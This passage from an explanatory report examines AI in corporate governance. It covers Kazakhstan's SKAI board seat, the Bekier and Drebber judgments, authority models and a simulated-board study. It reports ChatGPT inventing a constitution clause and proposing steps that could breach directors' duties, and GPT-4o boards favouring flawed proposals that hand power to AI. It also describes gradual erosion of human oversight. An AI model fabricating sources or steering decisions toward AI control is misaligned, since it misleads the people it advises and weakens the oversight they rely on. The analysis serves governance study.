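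Ospanov, writing for the law firm Unicase, finds this unconvincing. The special law specifies who elects the directors but has no rule on who is eligible, and it provides that the general company law applies to the fund unless the special law has a different rule. If the power to elect directors removed the natural-person requirement, the government could also appoint a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law doesn't permit. Ospanov's reading is much more natural.

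The dispute matters because an invalid director can make the board's decisions invalid. An absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. Suppose a board consists of six people and SKAI, and a quorum is more than half of the directors. The board receives ballots from three of the people and one from SKAI. If SKAI is a director, four of seven directors have voted and the decision stands. If it isn't, only three of six have voted, so there is no quorum and the vote is invalid.

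The fund's board decides on bond issues, share sales and large acquisitions, so investors could lose money if a court cancelled one of its decisions. Only certain people can bring such a challenge. A director can sue if the board broke the rules and the director was absent or voted against the decision. A shareholder can sue if the decision harmed its own rights or the company's. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, which makes a lawsuit less likely but still possible. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

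### The people who operate it

Directors in Kazakhstan are not allowed to delegate their duties to anyone else. But SKAI can't gather documents or sign a ballot, so people must upload the documents, configure the system for meetings and complete the ballot on its behalf. Ospanov points out that this could count as delegation. It could also give those people considerable influence. An operator who leaves out an unfavourable audit report, or words a question so that approval seems the obvious answer, may change SKAI's vote.

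Independence is even harder to establish. A human independent director is supposed to have no ties to the managers they oversee. Samruk-Kazyna itself introduced SKAI, and one of the fund's portfolio companies hosts it. The fund also uses the name for a wider set of AI assistants it is developing for purchasing, finance, investment and other work. If the SKAI director shares software or staff with these assistants, management is running part of the board that oversees it.

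The fund could reduce this problem by putting the system under the board's audit committee, whose members are all human independent directors. The committee could choose the operators, log everything they upload and have an outside firm test the system with altered papers. Management would then have no more access to SKAI than to any other director.

### From independent director to pilot

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator has concluded that the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI kept its seat. Later documents describe the seat more cautiously. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of its sustainability report, gives the board eight members and four independent directors, all four of them human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway company filed in Hong Kong in mid-2026,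 is more cautious still and describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

Calling it a pilot may mean that the government plans to test SKAI before deciding whether to keep it. The legal objection still applies to a pilot, because the company law has no exception for temporary directors who aren't human. It is also unclear from the filing whether SKAI's votes still count towards a majority. When the government added another human director in April 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) put the board at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

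In November 2026 the security service detained Zhakupov on suspicion of corruption, according to Радио Азаттык's *В Казахстане по подозрению в коррупции задержали главу «Самрук-Казына» и железнодорожной компании*. Nothing connects the case to SKAI. On December 1 the government made Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of the capital, the fund's chief executive, and Tokayev gave officials a month to draw up reforms for the fund.

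Tokayev wants the fund to lead Kazakhstan's adoption of AI, but he warned its new managers that AI must not become a toy, as Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева* reports. Neither that report nor Kemelova's mentions SKAI's seat. The reforms could confirm the seat, make it an observer's post or abolish it.

### The case for AI directors

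Legal scholar Zhaoyi Li makes a detailed case for AI directors in the law review article *Artificial Fiduciaries*. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another's interests, as directors must for their company. Li argues that human independent directors lack time and inside information, and often hesitate to oppose a chief executive they know socially. An AI system could read every board paper, and it has no friendships or career to protect. Li proposes that AI directors sit alongside humans, under duties adapted to what software can do.

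This is a serious argument, because decades of reform haven't removed those weaknesses. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, likewise told Birchall that AI can call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts.

But most of these benefits don't require a vote, because an adviser can read every paper and challenge the chief executive just as well as a director can. Li's argument is strongest when human directors are so loyal to management that they would ignore good advice, since they would still have to count an AI's vote. However, a single AI vote can't defeat a united board, so it would achieve little on the boards that most need it unless some of the human directors were already willing to object.

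The argument also depends on the AI director being independent, which SKAI's circumstances put in doubt. Management may have chosen the software, supplied its documents and decided when to update it, even though the software has no personal ties to managers. A chief executive might find it easier to change an AI director's settings than to persuade a human director.

### Who answers for the AI system's vote

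Most opponents of AI directors first raise the problem of liability. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," McEnteggart told Birchall, adding that nobody can vouch for its fitness to serve on a board. SKAI has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose if it votes for a disastrous acquisition.

Part of this objection can be answered, because liability exists partly to compensate the company, and an insurer or the system's developer could promise to pay. *Outsourcing the Board*, by the legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, proposes letting firms serve as directors. Such a firm could use AI to reach its decisions, and a court could still order it to pay because it is a legal person. Moreover, human directors of Delaware companies rarely pay for carelessness with their own money.

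The objection is stronger when it concerns directors' conduct. A human director who might face questions in court has a reason to read the papers, object on the record and resign if management hides something. Insurance gives an AI system no such reason. It might give the developer one, but the developer doesn't attend the meetings and may know nothing about the company's business. Somebody would have to answer for each vote, and the obvious candidates are the people who configure the system and choose what it reads. If the law made them responsible, it would be reasonable to ask why one of them shouldn't hold the seat and use the AI system as an adviser.

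An AI vote can also commit a company to a decision that only half of its accountable directors supported, if three people and an AI system outvote three other people. Pippa Begg runs Board Intelligence, a company that makes AI software for boards. She expects AI to sit in on meetings and interrupt directors who are making a mistake, but she told Birchall that giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

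### What one vote changes

Suppose the pump company's board has six human directors and gives its AI system a seventh vote. If everyone votes and a simple majority wins, the AI vote decides the result only when the humans split three to three, because even a four-to-two majority stands whichever way the system votes.

Ties are rare on boards that usually agree. If each of the six directors independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting a proposal, they would tie about 1.5 percent of the time. If each were as likely to oppose it as to support it, they would tie about 31 percent of the time. The AI vote therefore matters most on decisions that divide the human directors, when the board has the most reason to keep talking or ask for more information. Without the AI vote, a chair with a casting vote would settle the tie and have to defend the choice.

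Samruk-Kazyna's board was in almost exactly this position in 2025. It had six human members when SKAI joined. A seventh joined in December but took part in no meetings that year, so SKAI voted alongside at most six people. Seven humans, however, could approve a proposal by four to three, and SKAI could turn that result into a tie by voting against it.

Unlike a vote, advice has to persuade someone to have any effect. If the pump company's system warns that the rival is about to lose its largest customer, the warning could change all six directors' minds, which is far more than one vote could do. If the warning is wrong, any director can check it and disregard it, whereas a vote counts even when it is based on an obvious error.

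A system that both advises and votes also counts the same evidence twice. SKAI makes recommendations on each agenda item and then votes on it. Suppose the pump company's system values the rival at £444 million, and three directors support the purchase because they trust that figure. The system then casts the fourth vote in favour, based on the same valuation. The minutes would show four votes to three, although all four might depend on a single discount rate in the valuation that nobody had examined.

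## ASIC v Bekier: directors who read their papers through AI

An AI system can affect a board's decisions by summarising the papers that directors read before they vote. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) identifies *ASIC v Bekier* as the first Australian case to discuss AI in this setting. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia decided the case on March 5, 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, had sued 11 current and former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino operator, over its handling of money-laundering risks. The case did not involve AI, but Lee discussed it because Star's board packs ran to hundreds of pages and he knew that directors given such packs were already using software to help with them.

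### What Star's managers left out

Star did business with junkets, which bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often arrange credit for them. Star's turnover from Suncity, the largest junket, was about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity an exclusive gaming room. In 2018 managers learned that people there were presenting large amounts of cash and exchanging cash for chips.

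HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) reports that much of what managers knew never reached the board. In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG reported deficiencies in how Star vetted and monitored junkets. The non-executive directors received only a summary, which omitted the deficiencies, and heard that management had agreed on actions in response. In June 2019 Paula Martin, Star's general counsel and company secretary, received a report linking Suncity to criminal enterprises and did not tell the board. The directors later asked for information about press allegations against a rival casino. The allegations also named Suncity, but Martin removed details about Suncity and its chief executive from a colleague's draft of the board paper.

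Star also misled its bank. Customers used Chinese payment cards to withdraw money for gambling, which the card company prohibited. When the bank asked questions, Star described hotels, restaurants and tourism without mentioning gambling.

Lee found that Martin and the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached their duty of care under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. He dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors. Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial. In June 2026 Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Martin received a A$400,000 fine and a seven-year ban. *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reports that she has appealed against the findings. ASIC chose not to appeal the dismissal of its claims against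 the non-executives.

Some commentary gets this result wrong. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) calls the case a finding against a casino board. Australasian Lawyer's *ASIC faults Star Entertainment directors over junket and UnionPay failures* refers to breaches by "directors and officers", which is accurate only because Bekier was a director as well as chief executive.

### Why the non-executive directors won

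In November 2017 and February 2018, Star's board approved higher credit limits for two junket operators, each time by written resolution without a meeting. ASIC argued that the non-executives should have used these decisions to ask whether Star should deal with the operators at all. Lee disagreed, finding that the directors could reasonably focus on whether the operators would repay the money and assume that managers would raise any more serious concerns. Both operators were long-standing customers, and an independent report and a government review had recently found Star's controls satisfactory.

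After the first approval, a director asked for a paper on the operator, a Mr Qin. It arrived in December in a 235-page board pack. A background check in one of its appendices noted that China had reportedly detained Qin in 2012 over alleged money laundering, but the paper itself didn't refer to this entry. A director who found it could no longer have voted against the credit increase, but could still have asked whether Star should keep Qin as a customer.

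ASIC had also made its case harder by arguing that the executives hadn't kept the board informed. Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, add that the non-executives didn't give evidence, so Lee had to work largely from minutes and emails. ASIC couldn't prove that a reasonable director with the non-executives' knowledge would have taken the steps it said they should have taken.

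In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, however, Lee (2026) warned against reading the dismissal as approval of how the board had worked. He had seen little sign of vigilant directors asking hard questions, and pointed out that the claims had failed as ASIC had framed them.

### Why a long board pack is no excuse

The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee responded by citing *ASIC v Healey* (2011), in which another Federal Court judge, John Middleton, held that a board can and must control the information it receives. Directors who receive too much must therefore tell management to send something they can use.

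*Healey* concerned Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. Its directors had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on the company's staff and auditors, but Middleton found that they had breached their duties by not reading the accounts carefully enough themselves.

Centro's directors lost and Star's non-executives won, but both results are consistent with the rule that volume is no excuse. The Centro error was in the accounts the directors were approving, and it concerned debts they had reason to know about. Star's non-executives were approving credit limits, and the most serious facts were in documents that managers had withheld or in an appendix that nobody had mentioned to them. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) is right that courts don't accept overload as a defence, but a regulator still has to prove what a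 careful director would have noticed, and that is harder when management has buried the warning.

### What Lee allowed and what he did not

*AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, explains that Lee thought long packs had come to serve two purposes. Officially they inform the board, but they also protect their writers, who can later point out that everything was in there. Directors respond by reading what looks central, skimming the rest and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

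Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using AI to deal with the overload of papers, and he thought principled and open use could relieve some of it. But directors must still read and question the papers themselves. Managers must also supply papers that a person can digest without AI, so they can't keep sending enormous packs on the assumption that directors will use AI to summarise them.

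He was most concerned about directors who rely on AI summaries privately, without an agreed board policy. Shadow AI Watch, a site about AI governance, quotes him as saying that collective governance requires transparency about "how information is being reduced and relied upon". Suppose four of the pump company's six directors have read only an AI summary and the other two don't know this. Those two may let a weak point pass because they think four colleagues have checked it. The company secretary also can't correct an error in a summary she has never seen.

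Lawyers disagree about how far this lets directors use AI. Maddocks concludes that directors still have no clear pathway for using it in their duties. Sharry and colleagues suggest several uses, such as looking for anomalies in financial reports, turning papers into audio and preparing questions for management. Their reading is closer to Lee's view, since he expressly accepted that AI could help. Maddocks also suggests that Lee kept judgment for humans partly because current AI models reason poorly. But his stated reason was that the duty is personal, so a much better model wouldn't remove it.

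### How much weight the remarks carry

These remarks are obiter dicta, which means Lee didn't need to make them to decide the case. They take up about eight of the judgment's 1,959 paragraphs. Other courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them.

They still matter in practice, because Australian courts have said little else on the subject. Shadow AI Watch reports that Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, endorsed them in a speech four days after the judgment. His endorsement suggests how the regulator might argue a future case. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has since expressed a similar view in a lecture, which isn't binding either. The law firm Simpson Grierson reports that he found it "extremely doubtful" that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopted an AI tool's advice.

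A director who reads only an AI summary is at risk even if no court follows Lee's remarks, because the rule in *Healey* already requires directors to understand what they approve, whatever they use to read it.

### A valid vote on an incomplete summary

A summary can defeat a reserved power even when everyone follows the rules on who decides. Suppose the board pack for the pump company's £400 million purchase is 235 pages long, like Star's. On page 212, in an appendix, the company's lawyers warn that the rival's largest customer can cancel its contract if the rival is sold. The customer provides £8 million of the rival's £30 million in yearly cash. The main paper doesn't mention the warning.

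A director gives the pack to an AI system and asks for a two-page summary, which has to leave out more than 99 percent of the text. The system gives most of the space to what the main paper emphasises, such as the valuation, the expected savings and the bank loan, and drops a warning that appears once near the end. The other five directors use the same system and get much the same summary.

They meet, ask sensible questions about the savings and the loan, and approve the purchase unanimously. The vote is formally valid. All six directors were present, the purchase was on the list of reserved matters, and any director could have voted no. But if the customer leaves, the merged business's expected gain falls from £40 million a year to £32 million. At a discount rate of 9 percent, that is worth £356 million, or £44 million less than the price. A board that knew about the warning would probably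 have refused the deal or made the price depend on the customer staying.

Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes. Somebody would have noticed if the summary had valued the rival at £4 billion, but nothing on the page shows that a warning is missing. NACD, the American association of company directors, said in 2024 that the only way to know whether an AI summary is good is to read the whole report, which defeats the purpose of having a summary.

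### Who left the warning out

At Star, managers caused the most serious omissions. The board received a summary that left out the deficiencies KPMG had found, and no software could have recovered them from that summary. Directors can find out what such a summary omits only by looking beyond it, for example by asking KPMG for the full report or questioning its staff without managers present.

In the pump company's case, management did supply the warning, though it was poorly placed, and the directors' own software removed it. This difference affects who is responsible. Star's non-executives could rely on Bekier and Martin because both were officers with a duty to raise serious risks, and the directors had no reason to distrust them. The pump company's directors couldn't say that an officer had failed to tell them about the customer. They had chosen the software, which owes them no duty, and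 Delaware's protection for directors who rely on others would apply just as poorly to reliance on software.

Managers may also use AI to write the board pack. Martin knew what she had removed, but if managers' software drops the lawyers' warning while drafting the main paper, the finance director may present the paper without knowing that anything is missing. Even if the finance director is honest, the board would be no better informed, and questioning her would not help unless she had read the appendix. Lee therefore wanted both the managers who prepare packs and the directors who read them to be open about their use of AI.

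### Whether software finds what tired readers miss

One reply is that people miss things too. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* notes that non-executives are short of time and that many sit on several boards. A director who reaches page 212 at midnight may miss the lawyers' warning, whereas software doesn't get tired.

This reply is stronger when the AI system is compared with a single director than with a whole board. Suppose each director who reads the pack has a 30 percent chance of noticing the warning, and the AI summary has a 70 percent chance of including it. Only one director has to notice the warning and mention it at the meeting. If six directors read the pack independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 88 percent. If all six read only the same summary, the chance falls to 70 percent. If they read both, it rises above 96 percent.

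The 88 percent figure probably overstates how well the humans would do, because tired people tend to skip the same appendices. If all six always missed the same things, together they would do no better than one reader, at 30 percent, and the software alone would reach 70 percent. So the case for using AI is strongest on boards whose members read badly, though it is still better if they read the pack as well.

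A director could ask the software to list every fact in the appendices that might count against the purchase, with page numbers, instead of asking for a two-page summary of the whole deal. The list is more likely to bring up page 212, and each fact takes about a minute to check, but the director still won't see anything the system failed to list. Maddocks notes that some academics think directors have a positive duty to use AI. If searches like this become routine, it will be harder for a director to argue that a careful reader would have missed the appendix.

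### How many directors already do this

Lee drew on AICD's *AI use by directors and boards*, a study based on interviews with chairs, non-executive directors and experts. It found that directors' use of AI in governance was still cautious and limited, but that individual directors were adopting it faster than their boards. Some directors had no access to their company's AI systems, and others faced restrictive policies or worried about legal risk. These barriers may partly explain the private use that concerned Lee, because a director without access to the company's system can still use a chatbot at home, which could expose confidential board papers.

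The interviews don't show how common private use is, and Australia has no good survey of it. Surveys elsewhere suggest it is widespread. In Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026), 82 percent of 104 directors of American public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a business school's survey from early 2026, found that three in four board members used AI in some form. NHH recruited respondents partly through LinkedIn and directors' associations, so the survey may have attracted people already interested in the subject.

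Other figures look much lower because they don't measure directors' own use of AI. In Canadian research that AICD cites, 86 percent of directors said that AI was not yet part of their board's regular strategy discussions. Many of them could still be using it on their own before meetings.

### Drebber: acting on ChatGPT's advice

In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, a case in which directors had relied on AI for advice. The company was Lanmar, a defence consultancy with about 40 employees. Its directors, Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes, each controlled a third of the shares. Drebber and O'Connor thought Landes was contributing too little and asked ChatGPT what to do about him.

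Cole and Cooper write in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee. It produced a plan that ended with removing him from management and leaving him a passive shareholder. Some steps in the plan, such as moving business opportunities to companies that excluded Landes, could have breached the directors' duties to Lanmar. Neely adds that ChatGPT cited a clause in the company's constitution that did not exist. Over several months, Drebber and O'Connor shut Landes out of an important tender, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and outvoted him on dividends.

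The judge, Ashley Black, held that Drebber and O'Connor had oppressed a shareholder, which in Australian law means treating one with commercial unfairness. They had excluded Landes from management without making a reasonable offer for his company's shares, and stopped paying dividends that the three had agreed to pay. Black appointed a receiver to sell all of Lanmar's shares, so they stand to lose the company too. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law.

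Before they consulted ChatGPT, Drebber and O'Connor had written to each other that Landes had to go, so Cole and Cooper seem to overstate the case when they call his treatment as an employee the ultimate catalyst for the dispute. ChatGPT gave them a plan that made forcing out a co-owner look like ordinary staff management. They never asked a lawyer, who could have told them to make a fair offer.

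The directors at Star lacked facts, but Drebber and O'Connor had the most important one. Landes had told them in writing that he was a director and not a member of staff, and they carried on with the plan anyway.

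## Why a legal right to decide can lose its effect: models of advice and authority

Star's non-executive directors had the right to question the casino's business with junkets, but managers withheld much of the information that would have led them to do so. Economists treat this gap between legal authority and actual control as a problem of information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who can always overrule a subordinate but often has no reason to, because the subordinate knows more. The paper draws on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials can control a bureaucracy they don't own. Its examples include a board and the company's managers, and the same mathematics applies to a board and an AI system.

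### How much a board checks

In the model, a board and an adviser face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one would do serious damage, so an uninformed board won't pick one at random. The board learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. An informed board chooses its favourite project, which brings it a benefit B. If only the adviser is informed, the adviser recommends its own favourite and the board approves it, because the alternative is to do nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

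The adviser's preferred project is worth αB to the board on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures alignment. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the board and the adviser prefer the same project. A human adviser may prefer a different project because it brings a promotion or less work. An AI system's choice may differ because its developer gave it the wrong goal, such as higher sales when the board wants profit.

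The adviser in effect decides whenever the adviser is informed and the board isn't. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, which is the adviser's real authority.

Investigating takes time and effort. Suppose it costs the board cE²/2, so that each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. The board's expected benefit is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2.

If the board studies a little more, it becomes a little more likely to get B. But it would have got αeB on average anyway by relying on the adviser, so the gain from extra study is only B(1 − αe). The extra cost is cE. The board stops studying where the two are equal:

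E = B(1 − αe)/c.

A board therefore studies less when its adviser is better informed or better aligned. If B and c are both 1 and the adviser is mediocre, with α at 0.6 and e at 0.5, the board chooses E = 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Out of 100 decisions, it makes 70 on its own knowledge, follows the adviser in 15 and does nothing in the other 15, so the adviser's real authority is 0.15. With an excellent adviser (α and e both 0.9), the board chooses E = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. It follows this adviser in 73 decisions out of 100, so the adviser's real authority is 0.73.

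The board has the legal right to overrule either adviser on every decision, but it has grounds to do so only when it and the adviser are both informed and disagree. That happens in 14 decisions out of 100 with the mediocre adviser and in fewer than 2 with the excellent one. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrides as one way to measure real authority, though they warn that an adviser who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

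### When approving without checking makes sense

After subtracting the effort spent on study, the board with the excellent adviser has an expected benefit of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for the board with the mediocre adviser. If a rule forced the first board to study as hard as the second, its benefit would fall to 0.70, because it would spend effort confirming advice that was usually right. So a board that approves most recommendations without much checking may be using its time well.

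This defence depends on the board being right about α. Suppose it believes that α is 0.9 when the true figure is 0.4. It still chooses E = 0.19, but its benefit is 0.46 instead of the 0.83 it expects. If it had known the true figure, it would have chosen E = 0.64 and had a benefit of 0.56. The board also has few chances to discover its mistake, because it finds a disagreement in only about 10 decisions out of 100. If it makes two large decisions a year, there is about a one in three chance that it will go five years without finding a disagreement.

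Rare large errors are harder still to detect. Suppose 95 percent of an AI system's recommendations each gain the company 1 unit, and the other 5 percent each lose it 20. On average, the company loses 0.05 units each time it follows a recommendation. Yet a board that approved ten in a row would have a 60 percent chance of seeing only good results, in which case it would probably conclude that the system was excellent.

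The basic model excludes this case by assuming that α is positive. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that an uninformed board loses all effective authority only because it prefers the adviser's project to no project. If one of the projects could be a disaster, the board can refuse to approve anything until the adviser proves that the recommended project isn't that one, even if the board has done no research of its own.

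An uninformed board needs evidence that its directors can verify, which economists call hard information. The clause that lets the pump company's largest customer leave is hard information, because a director can read the contract. A system's report that it is 95 percent confident in its valuation is soft information, and a board that accepts it is trusting the system. The right to refuse is therefore most useful to an uninformed board when the board can use it to make the adviser produce documents or calculations that someone else can check.

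### Too many decisions and too little time

A board usually has more than one matter to study. In Aghion and Tirole's version with several subordinates, the cost of study depends on the total amount of study across all of them, so each extra matter makes the others harder to study. If the board with the mediocre adviser has five such matters instead of one, the same cost formula gives an E of 0.14 for each matter, down from 0.70, and the adviser's real authority rises from 0.15 to 0.43 even though the adviser hasn't improved. A company that adds AI-generated proposals to a board's agenda can therefore shift real authority towards the system even if the proposals are mediocre.

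Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a board starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, has about a 10 percent chance per day, at first, of finding the answer, and loses a day's profit for each day it spends looking. If α is 0.9, the board should immediately approve any opportunity that will last 90 days or less. If α is 0.6, that limit falls to 15 days. The paper observes that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands. It also notes that an adviser whose preferred option differs from the board's might delay a proposal to avoid scrutiny, although a sensible board would then examine late proposals more closely.

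Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can halt the project later, at a cost. If halting an AI system's project would cost £5 million, a board that knows of a better project will still let the system continue unless the better project is worth over £5 million more. A power to halt projects can therefore protect a company from large mistakes while letting many small ones through.

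A board has a reason not to check a human adviser too much. In the full model, the adviser chooses how much effort to make (e), and makes less when the board is likely to take over the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation always keeps superiors somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates can expect their work to count. This argument is weaker for AI, because software doesn't lose motivation when people overrule it.

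However, people can lose motivation when the software is good. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organisation that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. An organisation that wants the person to keep learning about the options is more likely to leave the decision with that person and may invest less in making the AI reliable. Shareholders could face this problem with directors, who do the work of reading a board pack while the company gets most of the benefit. Deliberately buying worse software would be an expensive way to keep directors involved, so shareholders would do better to find another.

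### What the chief executive tells the board

A manager may also hold information that would make the board's own study easier. An informed board helps a manager who doesn't know what to do but may overrule one who does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager shares such information only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of the manager's benefit that remains, on average, when the board picks its favourite. If β is 0.6, a manager with an e of 0.5 would inform the board. If an AI system raised that manager's e to 0.9, the manager would do better to withhold the information.

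Ferreira and Li build a separate model of this problem that includes pay and dismissal. A chief executive works to find a deal and then tries to assess it. Nobody knows in advance how hard the deal is or how able she is, so without AI she has an even chance of being right. She checks her answer and learns whether it was wrong. If it was, she can keep it, ask an AI system in private, or ask the board. The company can't stop her from using AI or see whether she has.

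The board gives the chief executive better advice than the AI system does, but asking for it is risky for her because the request reveals that she couldn't assess the deal herself. A board that is free to dismiss her will then do so, since a new chief executive would probably be more able. In the model, shareholders choose the board's independence, meaning the probability that it will be willing to dismiss her. They want an independent board, but they also want her to ask for help when she needs it.

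In an example scaled from the numbers behind the paper's own illustrations, a successful deal is worth £100 million. The chief executive values keeping her job at £4.8 million and gets a £4 million bonus if the deal succeeds. The board can solve 60 percent of the deals she brings it, and shareholders have chosen a board with a 50 percent chance of being willing to dismiss her. If she asks for help, she can expect £2.4 million in bonus and £2.4 million from the chance of keeping her job, or £4.8 million in total. If she stays silent, she gets no bonus but keeps her job, which is worth the same amount, so she is just willing to ask.

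Now the chief executive gets an AI system that can solve 20 percent of the deals she can't. Staying silent is worth £5.6 million to her, because she keeps her job and has a one in five chance of the bonus. If nothing else changed, she would no longer reliably bring hard deals to the board. The company responds by making the board friendlier, which lowers the probability that it would dismiss her from 50 to 28 percent. Her bonus falls to about £3.3 million because she needs less pay to accept a safer job. She ends up no better off, and shareholders lose money because weak chief executives keep their jobs more often.

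In this final arrangement, she still tells the board and doesn't use the AI system as a substitute. The harm comes from her being able to use it that way, so a company that looked for the harm in records of her AI use might find nothing.

AI can also improve the chief executive's own analysis. The board again becomes less independent, and the probability of dismissal falls to 23 percent in the illustration. The company still gains overall, because she makes better decisions and costs less to motivate. Whether shareholders benefit from her use of AI therefore depends on how much it improves her own work and how much it replaces the board's advice.

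### When AI helps the board instead

If AI also makes directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and shareholders can choose a more independent board that she will still consult. But Ferreira and Li find that equal improvements for the chief executive and the board don't cancel out. In the example, AI gave the chief executive a 20 percent chance of solving a deal without the board. If it also raised the board's success rate by 20 points, to 80 percent, she would speak openly only to a board with at most a 42 percent chance of dismissing her. Returning that limit to 50 percent at the new, lower bonus would require a board success rate of 92 percent.

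More surprisingly, AI that lets directors discover the chief executive's problems for themselves makes no difference in the model. This conflicts with the hope that directors could use AI to study company data and depend less on executives. The result follows from an assumption that shareholders have already designed the board and the chief executive's bonus so that she volunteers everything. At Star, executives withheld information, so directors would have learned something new from another source. The model is more useful for designing a board than for deciding what directors should do when that design has failed.

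Several other assumptions limit the results. Severance pay is capped; without a cap, a company could often have a fully independent board by paying dismissed chief executives enough. The board's advice must be better than the AI system's, or the chief executive would never ask for it. In the model, she also always knows when her own answer is wrong, but Ferreira and Li cite experiments in which people who had an AI answer available largely stopped admitting ignorance and were right less often. A real chief executive may therefore not realise that she needs the board.

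Reserved matters give some protection here, because the pump company's chief executive needs the board's vote for a £400 million purchase. But she can still hide that she couldn't value the rival herself and took the figure from an AI system. The board would then vote without knowing how weak its main source was.

### Simulated boards and their trust in AI

If directors overestimate an AI system's alignment, they will check it too little. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used simulated directors to study how trust in AI affects a board's votes. Each board had five members, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o model with the same written personality. One personality trusted AI and thought human judgment was often slow or biased. Another was sceptical of AI and insisted on human oversight. A neutral personality used AI for routine support, and a generalist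 one was written with no mention of AI.

The boards voted on 77 short proposals, each attributed once to AI and once to a person, so each board cast 154 votes. Some proposals would have transferred executive decisions to autonomous AI agents, and the rest were ordinary operational changes. About half contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or a sum that didn't add up. Every board also received the same analysis from an AI adviser. The table gives the percentage of proposals that each type of board approved.

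| Board's attitude to AI | Flawed, gives decisions to AI | Flawed, ordinary | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100 | 72 | 97.5 |
| Neutral | 95 | 58 | 100 |
| Generalist | 55 | 47 | 97.5 |
| Sceptical | 13 | 17 | 97.5 |

Overall, the trusting boards approved 86.5 percent of the flawed proposals and the sceptical boards 14.9 percent. The sceptical boards did not reject more of the sound proposals. The neutral boards did nearly as badly as the trusting ones, so a practical attitude to AI gave little protection. Trusting and neutral boards were also most lenient towards flawed proposals that would have given AI more power. If real boards behaved like this, a board that trusted AI could keep handing over decisions and become steadily less likely to notice when handing one over was a mistake.

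Real boards may not behave like this. The sceptical directors were instructed that AI needs strict oversight and the trusting ones that it is objective and fast, so the instructions caused some of the difference. The directors voted without discussion, and no board mixed the four attitudes. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the proposals, checked them, supplied the analysis and cast the votes. Mao and colleagues offer the simulation as a way to compare boards under controlled conditions and don't claim that it reproduces human behaviour.

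They also suggest how a board might end up with members who trust AI. When language models compared two versions of the same person's CV, they usually chose the one that didn't express scepticism about AI. GPT-4o picked the trusting version over the sceptical one by 81 percentage points. When it compared different people, the margin shrank to about 6 points, because their qualifications mattered much more. Companies also rarely choose directors by having software sort CVs, so this is a weak explanation for why a board would trust AI too much.

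### Whether competition makes boards give way

A board might understand all of this and still check AI systems less because its competitors do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover. They expect that AI systems will eventually make business decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources better and faster than people. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then fall behind those that give it up, and investors would move their money to companies that can expand without waiting for people.

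The process would be hard to reverse. Companies that expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people to do it, so fewer people would later be able to check the work. Governments could try to protect human control, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

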